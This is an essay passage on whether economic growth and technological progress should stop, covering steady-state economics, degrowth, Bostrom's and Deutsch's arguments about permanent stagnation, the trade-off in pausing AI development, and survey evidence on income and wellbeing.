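Critics have attacked this from opposite sides. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, agrees that wasteful resource use is a problem but says that Daly misunderstands growth models, which were meant to answer limited questions and do not imply that growth is free of natural limits. This seems a fair defence of the models, though it doesn't show that growth can continue for thousands of years. Vettese (2020), in *Against Steady State Economics*, argues from the left that Daly overestimates how well regulation can hold a capitalist economy steady, and that tradable permits have mostly obstructed environmentalists. Firms that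 would profit from a looser quota have a reason to lobby for one every year, and the quota has to withstand that lobbying each time.

### Can a steady state be permanent?

Daly's own teacher, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, made the most fundamental objection. He pointed out that all economic activity uses up low entropy, meaning energy and matter in a concentrated, useful form. People can burn a tonne of coal only once, and part of every metal object wears away as dust. Even an economy of constant size therefore draws down a finite stock, and shrinking the economy only makes the stock last longer. In *The Steady State and Ecological Salvation* (1977), he attributed hopes of salvation through a stationary world to the appeal that the absence of change has always had for scholars.

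The economist Peter Victor calls this criticism potent but misinformed, and the dates support him. Daly had already written in 1974 that a steady state does not imply "eternal life for the economic system", and that throughput would eventually have to rise as the better ores ran out. He returned to the subject in *Fitting the name to the named* (2011), where he conceded that perpetuity is impossible and said that the goal should be longevity. He took his reformulation from one of Georgescu-Roegen's own footnotes. If S is the stock of resources on Earth and s is what one person needs for a year of good life, then

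total years of good life = S ÷ s

Under this formula, doubling the population halves the length of the plateau and leaves the total amount of life unchanged. Getting more life out of the stock requires lowering s, but only as far as life remains good. This total is close to Ord's area under a curve, with a fixed budget of resources limiting the area. Daly adds that Georgescu-Roegen never advocated a steady state, and once speculated that humanity's destiny might be a short and exciting life rather than a long and uneventful one.

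Recycling and energy determine how tight the budget is. In *Terrestrial and Solar Resources in a Steady State Economy*, Daly notes that the Sun's energy is practically unlimited in total but arrives at a limited rate. An economy that runs on sunlight therefore has enough energy to last a very long time, and the remaining constraint is minerals. Suppose that metal goods last 20 years, people recover 99% of the metal each time, and the ground holds ten times as much usable metal as the economy has in use. The yearly loss is then 0.05% of the stock in use, and the reserve lasts 20,000 years. If people recover only 90%, it lasts 2,000. These figures are invented, and people with plenty of energy could also extract metal from very poor ores, which the second law permits. But on these figures, the entropy objection seems weak against a plateau of a few thousand years and serious against one that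 has to last a million years with technology like today's.

### The stabilised run of *The Limits to Growth*

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens tried to test such a plateau with a computer model called World3. It tracks world population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources as they affect one another. In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in behaviour, growth continues until resources become expensive, and then industrial output, food and population fall during the twenty-first century.

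In the stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975 and investment in industry equals depreciation from 1990, so population and industrial capital stay constant. This isn't enough to prevent decline, so the run also assumes policies that cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 levels, make capital last longer, and move spending towards food, health and education. Average income then settles at about three times the world average of the time, or half the American average. Resources still run down, but slowly. When the modellers delayed the same policies until 2000, the plateau failed and shortages appeared before 2100. Even the successful run covers little more than a century, so it can't show whether a plateau could last thousands of years.

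The physicist Graham Turner later compared the model with real data and found that events were following the standard run most closely. Gaya Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four of the model's scenarios. A commentary on Resilience, a sustainability website, reports that the standard run still fitted well, but Herrington's two closest matches were a run with twice the resources and one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both, but only the run with more resources ends in collapse. The stabilised run fitted worst, which is unsurprising because no government adopted its policies.

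Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the inputs of a 2005 version of the model to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still showed overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, though most peaks were higher and came a few years later.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they sound. Nearly all the data come from years in which every scenario was still growing, and Herrington notes that the differences between scenarios were often not yet large. Recalibration changes the model's parameters but not its equations, so if the collapse comes from the model's structure, it will probably remain after any recalibration. In the standard run, industrial output falls from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s, so the next decade will test the model much better than the past five decades did.

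### How much a decent life requires

Later researchers have listed what a decent life needs and added up the energy and materials required. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger, Rao and Oswald, in *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), estimate that everyone alive in 2050 could live decently on about 15 gigajoules of energy per person a year, the same as running a 480-watt appliance continuously. World energy use would be more than 60% below today's and back at its 1960s level, despite a population three times as large as it was then.

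Under this modest standard, each person has about 15 square metres of living space at a comfortable temperature, 50 litres of clean water a day, enough food, and a few kilograms of new clothes and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Every household has a refrigerator and a computer, and everyone has access to health care and education. The estimate assumes that the whole world uses the most efficient technology available and that hardly anyone consumes much more than the standard.

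In *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (2024), Hickel and Sullivan use a similar list and find that 8.5 billion people could live at this standard on about 30% of the energy and materials the world uses now. Hickel and Sullivan would use the rest for further consumption, public facilities and science.

These estimates show that physical scarcity does not prevent a plateau at which nobody is destitute, even with existing technology. But they only measure what it would take to supply a certain set of goods, and they don't show that any economy would supply them to everyone. Most people in rich countries also live far above the minimum the estimates set, and many would regard a move to 15 square metres as a serious loss. A plateau at that level is attractive mainly if welfare rises very little beyond it, or if consuming less would make the plateau last much longer.

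### Living without growth

The largest recent statement of this position is *Post-growth* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Planetary Health* by Kallis, Hickel, O'Neill and colleagues. They define post-growth as replacing the goal of raising GDP with the goal of improving wellbeing within environmental limits. The review covers economic models of countries that manage without growth, how present-day welfare depends on growth, and how countries could meet needs with fewer resources. They also acknowledge that big questions remain about the politics of the transition and about relations between rich and poor countries.

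Many people who make this case also support degrowth, a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. Daly thought degrowth was compatible with a steady state. He believed the world economy was already too large to sustain and should shrink first, then hold steady.

Unemployment is the most obvious danger. If workers produce 1.5% more per hour each year while total output stays constant, the economy needs about 1.5% fewer hours of work each year. Either some people lose their jobs or everyone works less. If everyone works less, a country starting from the British man's 1,840 hours would reach Keynes's 780 in about 58 years. In *Steady State Economy* (2008), Daly insists that such an economy differs from a recession, comparing a growing economy to an aeroplane, which crashes if it tries to hover, and a steady-state economy to a helicopter, which can hover. The comparison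 is reasonable, but it also means that we can learn little from ordinary recessions about whether a steady-state economy would work.

Pensions are a common worry, although growth matters less to them than people often suppose. If today's workers pay for today's pensioners,

contribution rate = (pension ÷ wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

As long as pensions keep pace with wages, the share of wages needed to fund them depends on the number of pensioners per worker, not on growth. With the working lives and life expectancy that Crafts gives for 1931, a constant population would have about 11 retired men for every 100 still working. With the 2011 figures, it would have 38. If a pension is half the wage, the contribution rises from about 5.5% of wages to 19%. This cost comes from long life and a stable population, and later retirement would reduce it. Growth does make it easier to accept, because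 workers can pay more and still take home more than before.

Public debt depends on growth more directly. To keep its debt from rising relative to national output, a government needs a budget surplus, before interest, of roughly

debt relative to output × (interest rate − growth rate)

If a government's debt equals a year's output, and interest and growth are both 2%, it needs no surplus before interest payments to keep the debt from rising relative to output. If growth falls to zero and interest doesn't, it needs a surplus of 2% of output every year. Mill and his contemporaries expected returns on capital to fall as growth ended. If interest rates also fell to zero, there would be no extra burden, but nobody knows whether they would fall that far. A country that planned its plateau could pay down its debt first, while one forced onto a plateau might not have the chance.

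Poor countries are a harder problem, because Mill, Daly and most post-growth researchers agree that they still need to grow. Suppose that a sixth of the world's people have five times the average income of the rest, which is roughly true. For everyone to catch up with the rich, world output would have to triple. If output stayed where it is and everyone received the same, people in rich countries would lose two-thirds of their income. Supporters reply that what matters is access to particular goods, which the decent-living estimates suggest take little energy and material to provide. That would make the tripling unnecessary, but only if people in both rich and poor countries accepted a standard of living well below what the rich have now, which there is little historical reason to expect.

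The evidence that a country could manage all this is thin. Savin and van den Bergh, in *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), examined 561 studies and classified almost 90% as opinion rather than analysis. Few used data and fewer used formal models, and those with data often had small samples or unusual cases. Most of the few studies of public support concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody can collect data on an economy that has never existed, and that work such as the decent-living estimates is quantitative. But that work shows only what a plateau would need physically. Most of the doubt is about whether voters, firms and governments would keep to one, which that work doesn't test.

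A country that stops growing also has to live beside countries that do not. Mill wrote that, for the sake of its independence, a country should not fall far behind its neighbours. If two economies start out equal and only one keeps growing, at 2% a year, it will be 2.7 times as large as the other after 50 years and more than seven times as large after a century. Daly likewise calls growth the basis of national power and prestige. Georgescu-Roegen's programme of reforms, in *Minimal Bioeconomic Program* (1975), begins with a complete ban on producing weapons. He thought that the main arms-producing nations should be able to agree on this without difficulty if they were as wise as they claimed. They have not done so, and to stop growing they would have to agree to give up even more, because each country would lose much of its future income as well as its weapons.

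## The case against halting short of what technology allows

Georgescu-Roegen's ban on weapons needed only the main arms-producing nations to agree, but a permanent halt to technological development would need everyone to agree for as long as the plateau lasted. Partly for that reason, Bostrom considers an early plateau unlikely. He also thinks a permanent one would be an existential catastrophe, even if life on it were pleasant. The physicist David Deutsch argues that a society that stops creating knowledge will sooner or later meet a problem that destroys it. Someone could accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two.

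### Why technology is unlikely to level off early

Bostrom finds it implausible that technology will stay roughly where it is, because humanity would then have reached its final condition during the fastest period of change in its history. He calculated in the late 2000s that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, people would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. Growth has been slower since, but even 3% a year would make the economy about 3.6 times larger by 2050 and 16 times larger by 2100.

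Many specific technologies also look possible. For example, if medicine could hold a person's yearly risk of death at that of a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about a thousand years. Bostrom suggests that people who doubt such forecasts should ask whether they doubt that the technology is feasible or only that it will arrive so soon. Someone who is sure nobody will control ageing within 50 years may be much less sure about 10,000 years.

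According to Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, research that never stops will eventually yield every important basic capability that is possible. He reasons that neglected problems get easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough to solve them or people reach the same capability by another route. If he is right, funding decisions affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones people eventually have. People may still choose not to use them.

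The conjecture would be false if people kept doing research but never obtained some possible capability. No finite run of failures could prove it false, since a longer effort might still succeed. Someone could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before it has produced every possible capability. The conjecture is mainly useful for putting the burden of explanation on anyone who predicts an early plateau.

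One of the three explanations Bostrom considers is that physical law prevents anything much beyond the present human condition. He sees no sign of this, because known physics seems to allow radically different forms of life and the technologies needed to build them.

Another possible reason for a permanent halt is that the work is too hard. If it only takes many feasible steps, people will finish it eventually. A permanent barrier would have to be a task that nobody could break into steps, such as building a hugely complex system that tolerates no errors and whose parts nobody could test separately. There are some arguments for such barriers. The sociologist Charles Perrow found that safety mechanisms often add complexity and so create new ways for things to go wrong, much as hiring more guards makes it more likely that one of them is a traitor. But the barrier would have to block biotechnology,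 nanotechnology, AI and every other route at once, which Bostrom thinks unlikely.

He may be too quick to dismiss difficulty, because progress can become very slow even if every step is feasible. Suppose the first step takes a year and each later step takes twice as long as the one before. Humanity would complete 13 steps in 10,000 years and only 19 in a million. People living through this would hardly be able to tell it from a permanent plateau. If the number of researchers also kept shrinking, as it might in a world with fertility below replacement, technology could level off permanently without anyone having chosen it.

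### What a decision to stop would require

The remaining explanation is that humanity decides to stop. Bostrom says that enough people would first have to turn against technological development to halt a process that now looks unstoppable. The decision would then have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years or more. If each 25-year generation had a 1% chance of overturning it, the decision would have about a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

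A further condition is that the means of stopping must not themselves transform human life. Mind control or worldwide surveillance might prevent people from inventing things, but the result might no longer resemble the human condition that the plateau was supposed to preserve. This condition matters less than the others for living standards, because incomes and technology could stay level under total surveillance even if such a world might not count as a plateau in Bostrom's scheme. Bostrom accepts that a very stable political system of this kind could last a long time.

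His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the example of a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses such tools to make its government safe from rebellion. Stagnation might not need a world government. Many regions have struggled to build institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stalled or reversed for long periods. Bostrom still thought this group of outcomes much less likely than sudden extinction, and said they would deserve a closer look if growth slowed substantially.

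Banning even one technology for thousands of years would be hard. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider what such a ban on dangerous AI would require. A ban that permitted existing systems but nothing more powerful would have a fuzzy boundary. Governments could instead outlaw all machine learning, or even programming languages, but that would sacrifice much more. People would have to agree that AI threatened their existence, and then every government and company would have to give up large benefits while trusting its rivals to do the same. They cite the taboo on human cloning as a hopeful precedent. It has lasted about thirty years, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a pause but is weak evidence that a ban could last for millennia.

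These difficulties don't apply to Mill's or Daly's proposals, which leave people free to invent.

### Is permanent stagnation a catastrophe?

Under Bostrom's wide definition, an early plateau that never ended would be an existential catastrophe, however comfortable it was. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists permanent stagnation among the main types of existential catastrophe.

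The argument against halting permanently is that humanity would miss out on a vast amount of life. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years, or one part in 10¹⁶ of that. If extinction is terrible mainly because it destroys the future, then staying on Earth forever with limited technology is almost as terrible, because nearly as much is lost. A stagnation that ended after a thousand years would lose very little by comparison.

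Many people find this conclusion hard to believe. A future imagined by the philosopher Émile Torres, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Is existential risk a useless category*, shows why. Technology advances for one more decade, and researchers cure Alzheimer's, diabetes and heart disease and learn to prevent large epidemics. Life expectancy reaches 95, and the population settles at about 8 billion. Then progress stops permanently, and life continues in these conditions for a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

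About 84 quadrillion people would live in this future, roughly 700,000 times as many as have been born so far. They would be healthier than people are now and have more opportunities. It seems perverse to class their world with the death of everyone on Earth. One commenter wrote that this future would disappoint him at most, and that he would call an outcome a catastrophe only if it permanently pushed welfare or moral values far below today's level.

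He measures the loss against the present, while Bostrom measures it against what was possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, point out that Bostrom's definition makes the most optimistic possible future the standard, so missing an enormous gain counts as a catastrophe. They suggest defining an existential catastrophe instead as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which makes the standard what people could reasonably have expected just before the event.

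Under this test, whether Torres's plateau is a catastrophe depends on the odds. Suppose that the plateau is worth 1, a great future among the stars is worth 1,000, and extinction is worth nothing. If, before progress stops, humanity has an even chance of the great future or extinction, the expected value is 500. Stopping reduces it to 1, which is a catastrophe. But if the chance of the great future is only one in 10,000, and the alternative is extinction, the expected value is 0.1. Stopping then raises it tenfold, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call an "existential eucatastrophe", their term for a sudden large gain.

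On Bostrom's figures, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the great future would make the plateau a catastrophe. Anyone reluctant to decide a question on tiny chances of vast outcomes therefore has a reason to resist his conclusion, whichever of the two definitions they prefer.

How bad it would be to stop at a plateau also depends on population ethics. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, looks for events that would be about as bad as premature extinction. Her examples include a nuclear war that leaves a few survivors at subsistence forever, and a permanent dictatorship in which most people live badly. In all of her examples, either far fewer people live or they have much worse lives. Torres's plateau has neither feature when compared with the present, but it has only a tiny fraction of the people who would live in a galaxy full of happy people. If the value of the future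 is the sum of everyone's welfare, that difference is an enormous loss. Greaves notes that the implications are much less clear on person-affecting views, which give little or no weight to people who never come to exist.

It would help to discuss extinction risks and stagnation risks separately. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the EA Forum, draws this distinction and observes that preventing extinction is a priority on most ethical views, while the importance of preventing stagnation is more disputable. People have reason to want humanity to survive whether they would be content with Torres's plateau or regard it as a tragedy.

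Torres stipulates that people survive on the plateau for a billion years. One could also argue against an early plateau by denying that they could survive that long.

### Deutsch: problems that nobody can foresee

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that problems are inevitable because knowledge is always incomplete and each solution brings new problems. He also argues that they are soluble, because anything the laws of physics allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. This is close to Bostrom's conjecture, but Deutsch claims only that people can find the solutions, not that they will.

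His case against stopping depends on the limits of prediction. If people knew every problem they would ever face, they could work out the solutions in advance and then stop doing research. But nobody can know today what people will only discover later, so some dangers will always come as a surprise. Existing knowledge will sometimes be inadequate, and people will have to create more, often in a hurry.

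Deutsch calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice. Such a society stays the same by discouraging criticism and new ideas, which it needs when something unexpected happens. It may cope with familiar dangers for a long time, but eventually it will face one that it cannot handle with its customs.

One of his examples is a student of environmental science who told him in the 1970s that colour television had no future, because the sets needed europium to produce red light and known reserves were enough for only a few hundred million more of them. The shortage never came, and flat screens later replaced picture tubes. The student had wrongly assumed that televisions would always be made the same way. Anyone who, like Daly, estimates how long a plateau could last by dividing known resources by present needs risks the same mistake. But the student's assumption would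 be true in a society that really did stop inventing.

The historical record supports Deutsch less than this suggests. As Bostrom notes, technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice during most of human history, and the species survived. Deutsch could reply that many societies died out during that time while others carried on elsewhere. If a worldwide plateau failed, there would be no other society to take over. Prehistoric people also had no means of destroying themselves, whereas a civilisation that stopped now would still have nuclear weapons. Even so, the argument includes no estimate of how long a static society can last. "Eventually" might mean a century or a million years, and the case for an early plateau is much stronger if it means a million.

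Societies that keep learning may not survive either. Solutions may exist that nobody finds in time, and research also produces new dangers. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that free research and political liberty remain important goods even if the urn does contain a black ball. But someone can agree and still think that the next invention is too dangerous. Deutsch gives a good reason to think that standing still is unsafe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the same conclusion mathematically for any society whose hazard stays above zero, but Deutsch does not show that moving forward is safer.

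### Does research have to continue, or growth?

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, makes a similar case in more practical terms. He wants civilisation to last for millions or billions of years, but he is not convinced that slowing down would make catastrophe less likely. More knowledge, technology, infrastructure and wealth may be the best protection, since a richer society has more ways to respond when something goes wrong. He also thinks safety should be one of the aims of progress, and that researchers are right to look for dangers before the first disaster.

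Crawford distrusts arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge payoff, and he cares more about people who exist than about those who might, so he does not base this on Bostrom's enormous numbers. Growth therefore matters more to him than to Christiano. Over 500 years, an economy that grows by 3% a year ends up about 130 times as large as one that starts at the same size and grows by 2%. Over a million years, both run into physical limits, and the difference in growth rates matters only at the beginning.

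Crawford agrees that moral and social progress has fallen dangerously far behind material progress, and he has some sympathy for differential progress, the idea of advancing protective knowledge and institutions ahead of dangerous ones. But he doubts whether anyone knows how to do it. That doubt is reasonable, but it weakens his own case, because if people can't tell which technologies will be protective, they can't be confident that more technology in general will protect them.

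Neither argument shows that people have to consume more every year. Deutsch defines wealth as the range of physical changes people can bring about, and a society can extend that range while its members live in the same houses and eat the same food. Mill's stationary state is not static in Deutsch's sense, because invention continues in it. Deutsch's argument applies to a plateau in technology, but much less to one in income.

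Research needs resources, however, and may need more of them over time. Suppose a society with constant output spends 2% of it on research. If discoveries become harder to make, so that research spending must rise by 2% a year to maintain the same rate of discovery, research will take half of output after about 163 years. If output also grew by 2% a year, research would stay at 2% of it. These figures are only illustrative, but a society without growth whose discoveries kept getting harder would have to accept fewer of them or keep cutting what it spends on everything else.

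Protection against emergencies takes productive capacity as well as knowledge. Knowing how to make a vaccine is of limited use without factories that can make billions of doses. A society with constant output can build those factories by giving up something else. It could probably afford many such precautions at the income of today's rich countries, but it would have more trouble at the standard of living in the decent-living estimates, which leave little to spare.

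### Would never building advanced AI be a lasting loss?

Some people who give priority to the far future now apply Bostrom's argument about stagnation to AI. They say the scientific and organisational problems of settling other star systems, ending scarcity and defending the planet against every natural threat are far beyond unaided human ability. If advanced AI is practically necessary for these things and humanity never builds it, people might live much as they do now for another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills them. Nearly everything the future could have contained would be lost, just as if AI had killed everyone this century. On this view, pausing AI development has a serious risk of its own, because the pause could become permanent.

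The weakest premise is that AI is necessary. Some of the projects in question might take unaided people thousands of years, but 100,000 years leaves a lot of time to finish them. Bostrom's conjecture also implies that people who keep doing research tend to find other routes to the same capabilities. Going without AI might therefore cause a long delay rather than permanent stagnation. On Bostrom's figures, even a very long delay loses little value compared with what a small reduction in the risk of extinction would gain.

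On a person-affecting view, the delay matters much more. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom notes that if a desirable future had to include most people now living, even a smooth transition eighty years later could count as a major existential risk. He leaves open whether anyone should define a desirable future that way.

For people who value the far future as Bostrom does, extinction and permanent stagnation each lose nearly everything, so a pause is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than it increases the probability of permanent stagnation. For example, a 30-year pause that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 7% would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of permanent stagnation by about three percentage points or more.

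An increase that large seems unlikely if bans are as hard to maintain as Cappelen and colleagues suggest. The race between countries and companies that makes a pause hard to start would also make a permanent one hard to maintain. The danger of getting stuck would be greater if the pause depended on a world government that could enforce it indefinitely. Short of that, a generation that declines to build advanced AI leaves its descendants the choice of building it later, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to make that choice.

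## Does wellbeing level off as wealth grows?

How much people would lose if growth stopped depends on how much it would have improved their lives. Mill's and Daly's arguments require welfare to level off at or near the incomes of rich countries, while Christiano's requires only that it level off eventually, at any level of welfare. Economists have a standard formula for how the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, and survey researchers have asked hundreds of thousands of people how they feel. The evidence fits a late plateau much better than an early one, though almost all of it comes from people living ordinary human lives with present technology.

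### A curve that may have a ceiling

The economists' formula has one number, γ (gamma), that controls its shape. If c is what a person consumes in a year, the utility of that year is

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

The constant b determines how a year of life at a given level of consumption compares with not being alive. γ measures how sharply the curve bends. A 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about γ%. When γ is 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of c instead.

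With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, about 0.69, whether it takes a person from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200. Utility rises more and more slowly as consumption grows, but it has no upper limit.

With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, and the formula becomes u = b − 1/c, so utility stays below b however much consumption grows. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to utility, while doubling it from 100 to 200 adds 0.005.

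If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, but people may have to become much richer to get near it. The table shows how many times richer they would have to become to get half, or 90%, of all the utility that further consumption could ever give them.

| γ | Half of the remaining gain | 90% of the remaining gain | Years to reach 90% at 2% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 times richer | 10 times richer | 116 |
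| 1.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 233 |
| 1.26 | 14 times | about 7,000 times | 447 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | no ceiling | no ceiling | never |

These rows differ greatly for someone deciding whether to stop economic growth now. But the first three are nearly the same for Christiano, who is thinking about a future of perhaps millions of years, because welfare levels off within a few centuries in all of them. The formula in the last row has no ceiling, but physical limits would still keep welfare per person from rising forever. The economy would have doubled about 234 times by the time it reached Karnofsky's limit of several world economies per atom.

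### Estimating the curvature

Economists infer γ from people's decisions about insurance, investment and when to save. For example, someone with γ = 1 would accept an even chance of doubling their consumption or losing up to half of it. Someone with γ = 2 would risk losing no more than a third for the same chance of doubling it.

Working hours also provide evidence of how quickly extra money loses its value. If it does so quickly, people should respond to higher pay by working much less. Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, applied this reasoning to 33 studies of labour supply and estimated an average γ of about 1. A γ above 2 would mean that people cut their hours more sharply than any of the studies found. In the simplest models, γ = 1 means that rising wages leave hours unchanged, so the long working weeks that Keynes failed to foresee also suggest a γ not far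 above 1.

In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008) used happiness surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate that a 1% rise in income lowers the marginal utility of income by about 1.26%. They had to treat reported happiness as a direct measure of utility, so that a step from 5 to 6 is worth as much as a step from 8 to 9.

Health spending gives a different kind of evidence. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, set out to explain why Americans spent about 5% of national output on health in 1950 and about 15% in 2000. A richer person can buy more things for this year or try to buy more years. More things for this year bring less and less extra utility, but an extra year brings a whole year's utility. Measured in consumption, a year of life is worth

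utility of the year ÷ value of an extra unit of consumption

With γ = 2, this equals bc² − c. At high consumption, it roughly quadruples when consumption doubles, so people should be willing to give up a growing share of their income to live longer. With logarithmic utility, it only slightly more than doubles. Hall and Jones mainly used γ = 2 and projected that health would probably take more than 30% of output by the middle of this century.

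Health spending could also have risen because doctors had more treatments to sell, insurance hid the cost from patients, or care became more expensive, so the rise is weak evidence for any exact value of γ. The more useful part of the argument is that the ceiling applies to each year of a life, and people who could buy little else of value would still gain from living longer. Welfare could therefore keep rising after consumption levels off, as long as lifespans are still growing.

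None of these estimates comes from a society a thousand times richer than today's, and γ might not stay constant as wealth grows that much. The value of γ also affects how much extinction risk would be justified for the sake of growth.

### What richer people report

The claim that happiness stops rising at a comfortable middle-class income goes back mainly to *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010). Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses that the polling company Gallup collected from Americans in 2008 and 2009. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness the previous day. It also asked them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best.

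Each doubling of household income was associated with roughly the same rise on the ladder, with no sign of levelling off even well above $120,000 a year. Daily mood, however, improved with income only up to about $75,000.

Matthew Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions were missing further improvement. More than 80% of the answers from higher earners were already at the top of the scale, so someone who went from fairly happy to very happy would have given the same answer. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he prompted 33,391 employed American adults by phone at random moments to rate how they felt right then on a sliding scale. Across 1.7 million reports, mood rose with the logarithm of income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below. The sample was not representative, although its range of incomes closely matched the census.

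Kahneman and Killingsworth then analysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that average happiness kept rising with income, but among the least happy 15% or so it hardly rose once income passed $100,000. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above that income than below it. They suggested that money beyond that point does little for miseries such as bereavement, heartbreak and clinical depression.

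Even this flattening may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint team took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a straight line fit about as well as a bent one. There were too few people above $200,000 to tell.

So daily mood shows no clear ceiling within ordinary incomes, but money makes little difference to it. In the phone data, the median person in a household earning $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person in one earning $15,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. Even if that slope continued until everyone was a thousand times richer, mood would improve by only about 12 points. Some studies find no link at all between income and daily happiness. *Money Does Not Always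 Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites such results from an American survey of how people spend their time and from a German household survey.

Life satisfaction, which is closer to what the ladder measures, is more strongly linked to money, and the link holds among the very rich. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups from earlier studies, one of 49 people and the other of 2,129. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale and the wealthy groups close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between middle earners and the wealthy was nearly three times the gap between low and middle earners.

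A logarithmic curve would produce something like this. An income of $75,000 is about two doublings above $20,000, and six more doublings reach $4.8 million a year. But nobody asked the wealthy groups about their moment-to-moment moods. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* also cites a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in which additional wealth barely predicted happiness. The two findings may be compatible, since most millionaires are probably within a few doublings of one another.

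Happiness may also raise income. Lottery winners are a better test, because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of fading, but had much smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

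It therefore matters which measure is closer to welfare. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a day spent alone reduced positive feelings about seven times as much as a fourfold rise in income increased them, but it affected ladder scores less than the income did. If a good life consists of good days, there is some reason to think that rich countries are already close to the most welfare that money can bring. That reason is much weaker if we trust people's judgement of their lives as a whole.

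### When everyone gets richer

All of these studies except the lottery one compare richer and poorer people living at the same time, and lottery winners get rich while their neighbours do not. So the studies don't show what happens when everyone gets richer together, which a society needs to know when deciding whether to stop growing.

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that economic growth might do very little to make people happier. At any one time, richer people are happier than poorer people, and richer countries are happier than poorer ones. Yet over the long run, countries that grow faster do not seem to become happier faster, which is known as the Easterlin paradox. The philosopher Michael Plant defends it in a talk, *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022), using figures that Easterlin and the economist Kelsey O'Connor took from two international surveys.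 An extra percentage point of annual growth would take 1,000 years to raise average life satisfaction by one point out of ten according to one survey, and 500 years according to the other.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, concluded that there was no paradox. They found that average wellbeing rises with national income about as steeply as individual wellbeing rises with income within a country, and they found no income level at which it stops rising. Countries also tended to become happier as they grew richer, although the evidence for this was weaker. They argued that changes in the survey questions had hidden an improvement in Japan, which is often cited as an example of growth without greater happiness. The United States remained an exception. Macmillan Learning notes that Americans are about three times richer than they were 65 years ago, but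 their morale has not improved.

Much of the dispute is about which countries to include. Many formerly communist countries entered the surveys just after their economies had collapsed, and both income and satisfaction then recovered. Growth and happiness rise together when these countries are in the sample. Easterlin and O'Connor leave them out because recovering from a slump is different from growing over the long run, and Plant agrees. Excluding them is reasonable, but it removes some of the largest income changes from already rather limited data.

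The remaining data may be unable to settle the matter. In Kahneman and Deaton's American sample, people with four times the income rated their lives 0.64 of a point higher on the ladder, or about a third of a point per doubling. A country that grew one percentage point faster than another for 28 years, the average period in the longer survey, would end up 32% richer. At the American rate, that would correspond to about 0.13 of a point. Unemployment, corruption or changes in family life could easily move a national average by more than that. Easterlin and O'Connor's figures imply between 0.07 and 0.14 of a point per doubling, which is smaller than the American figure but above zero.

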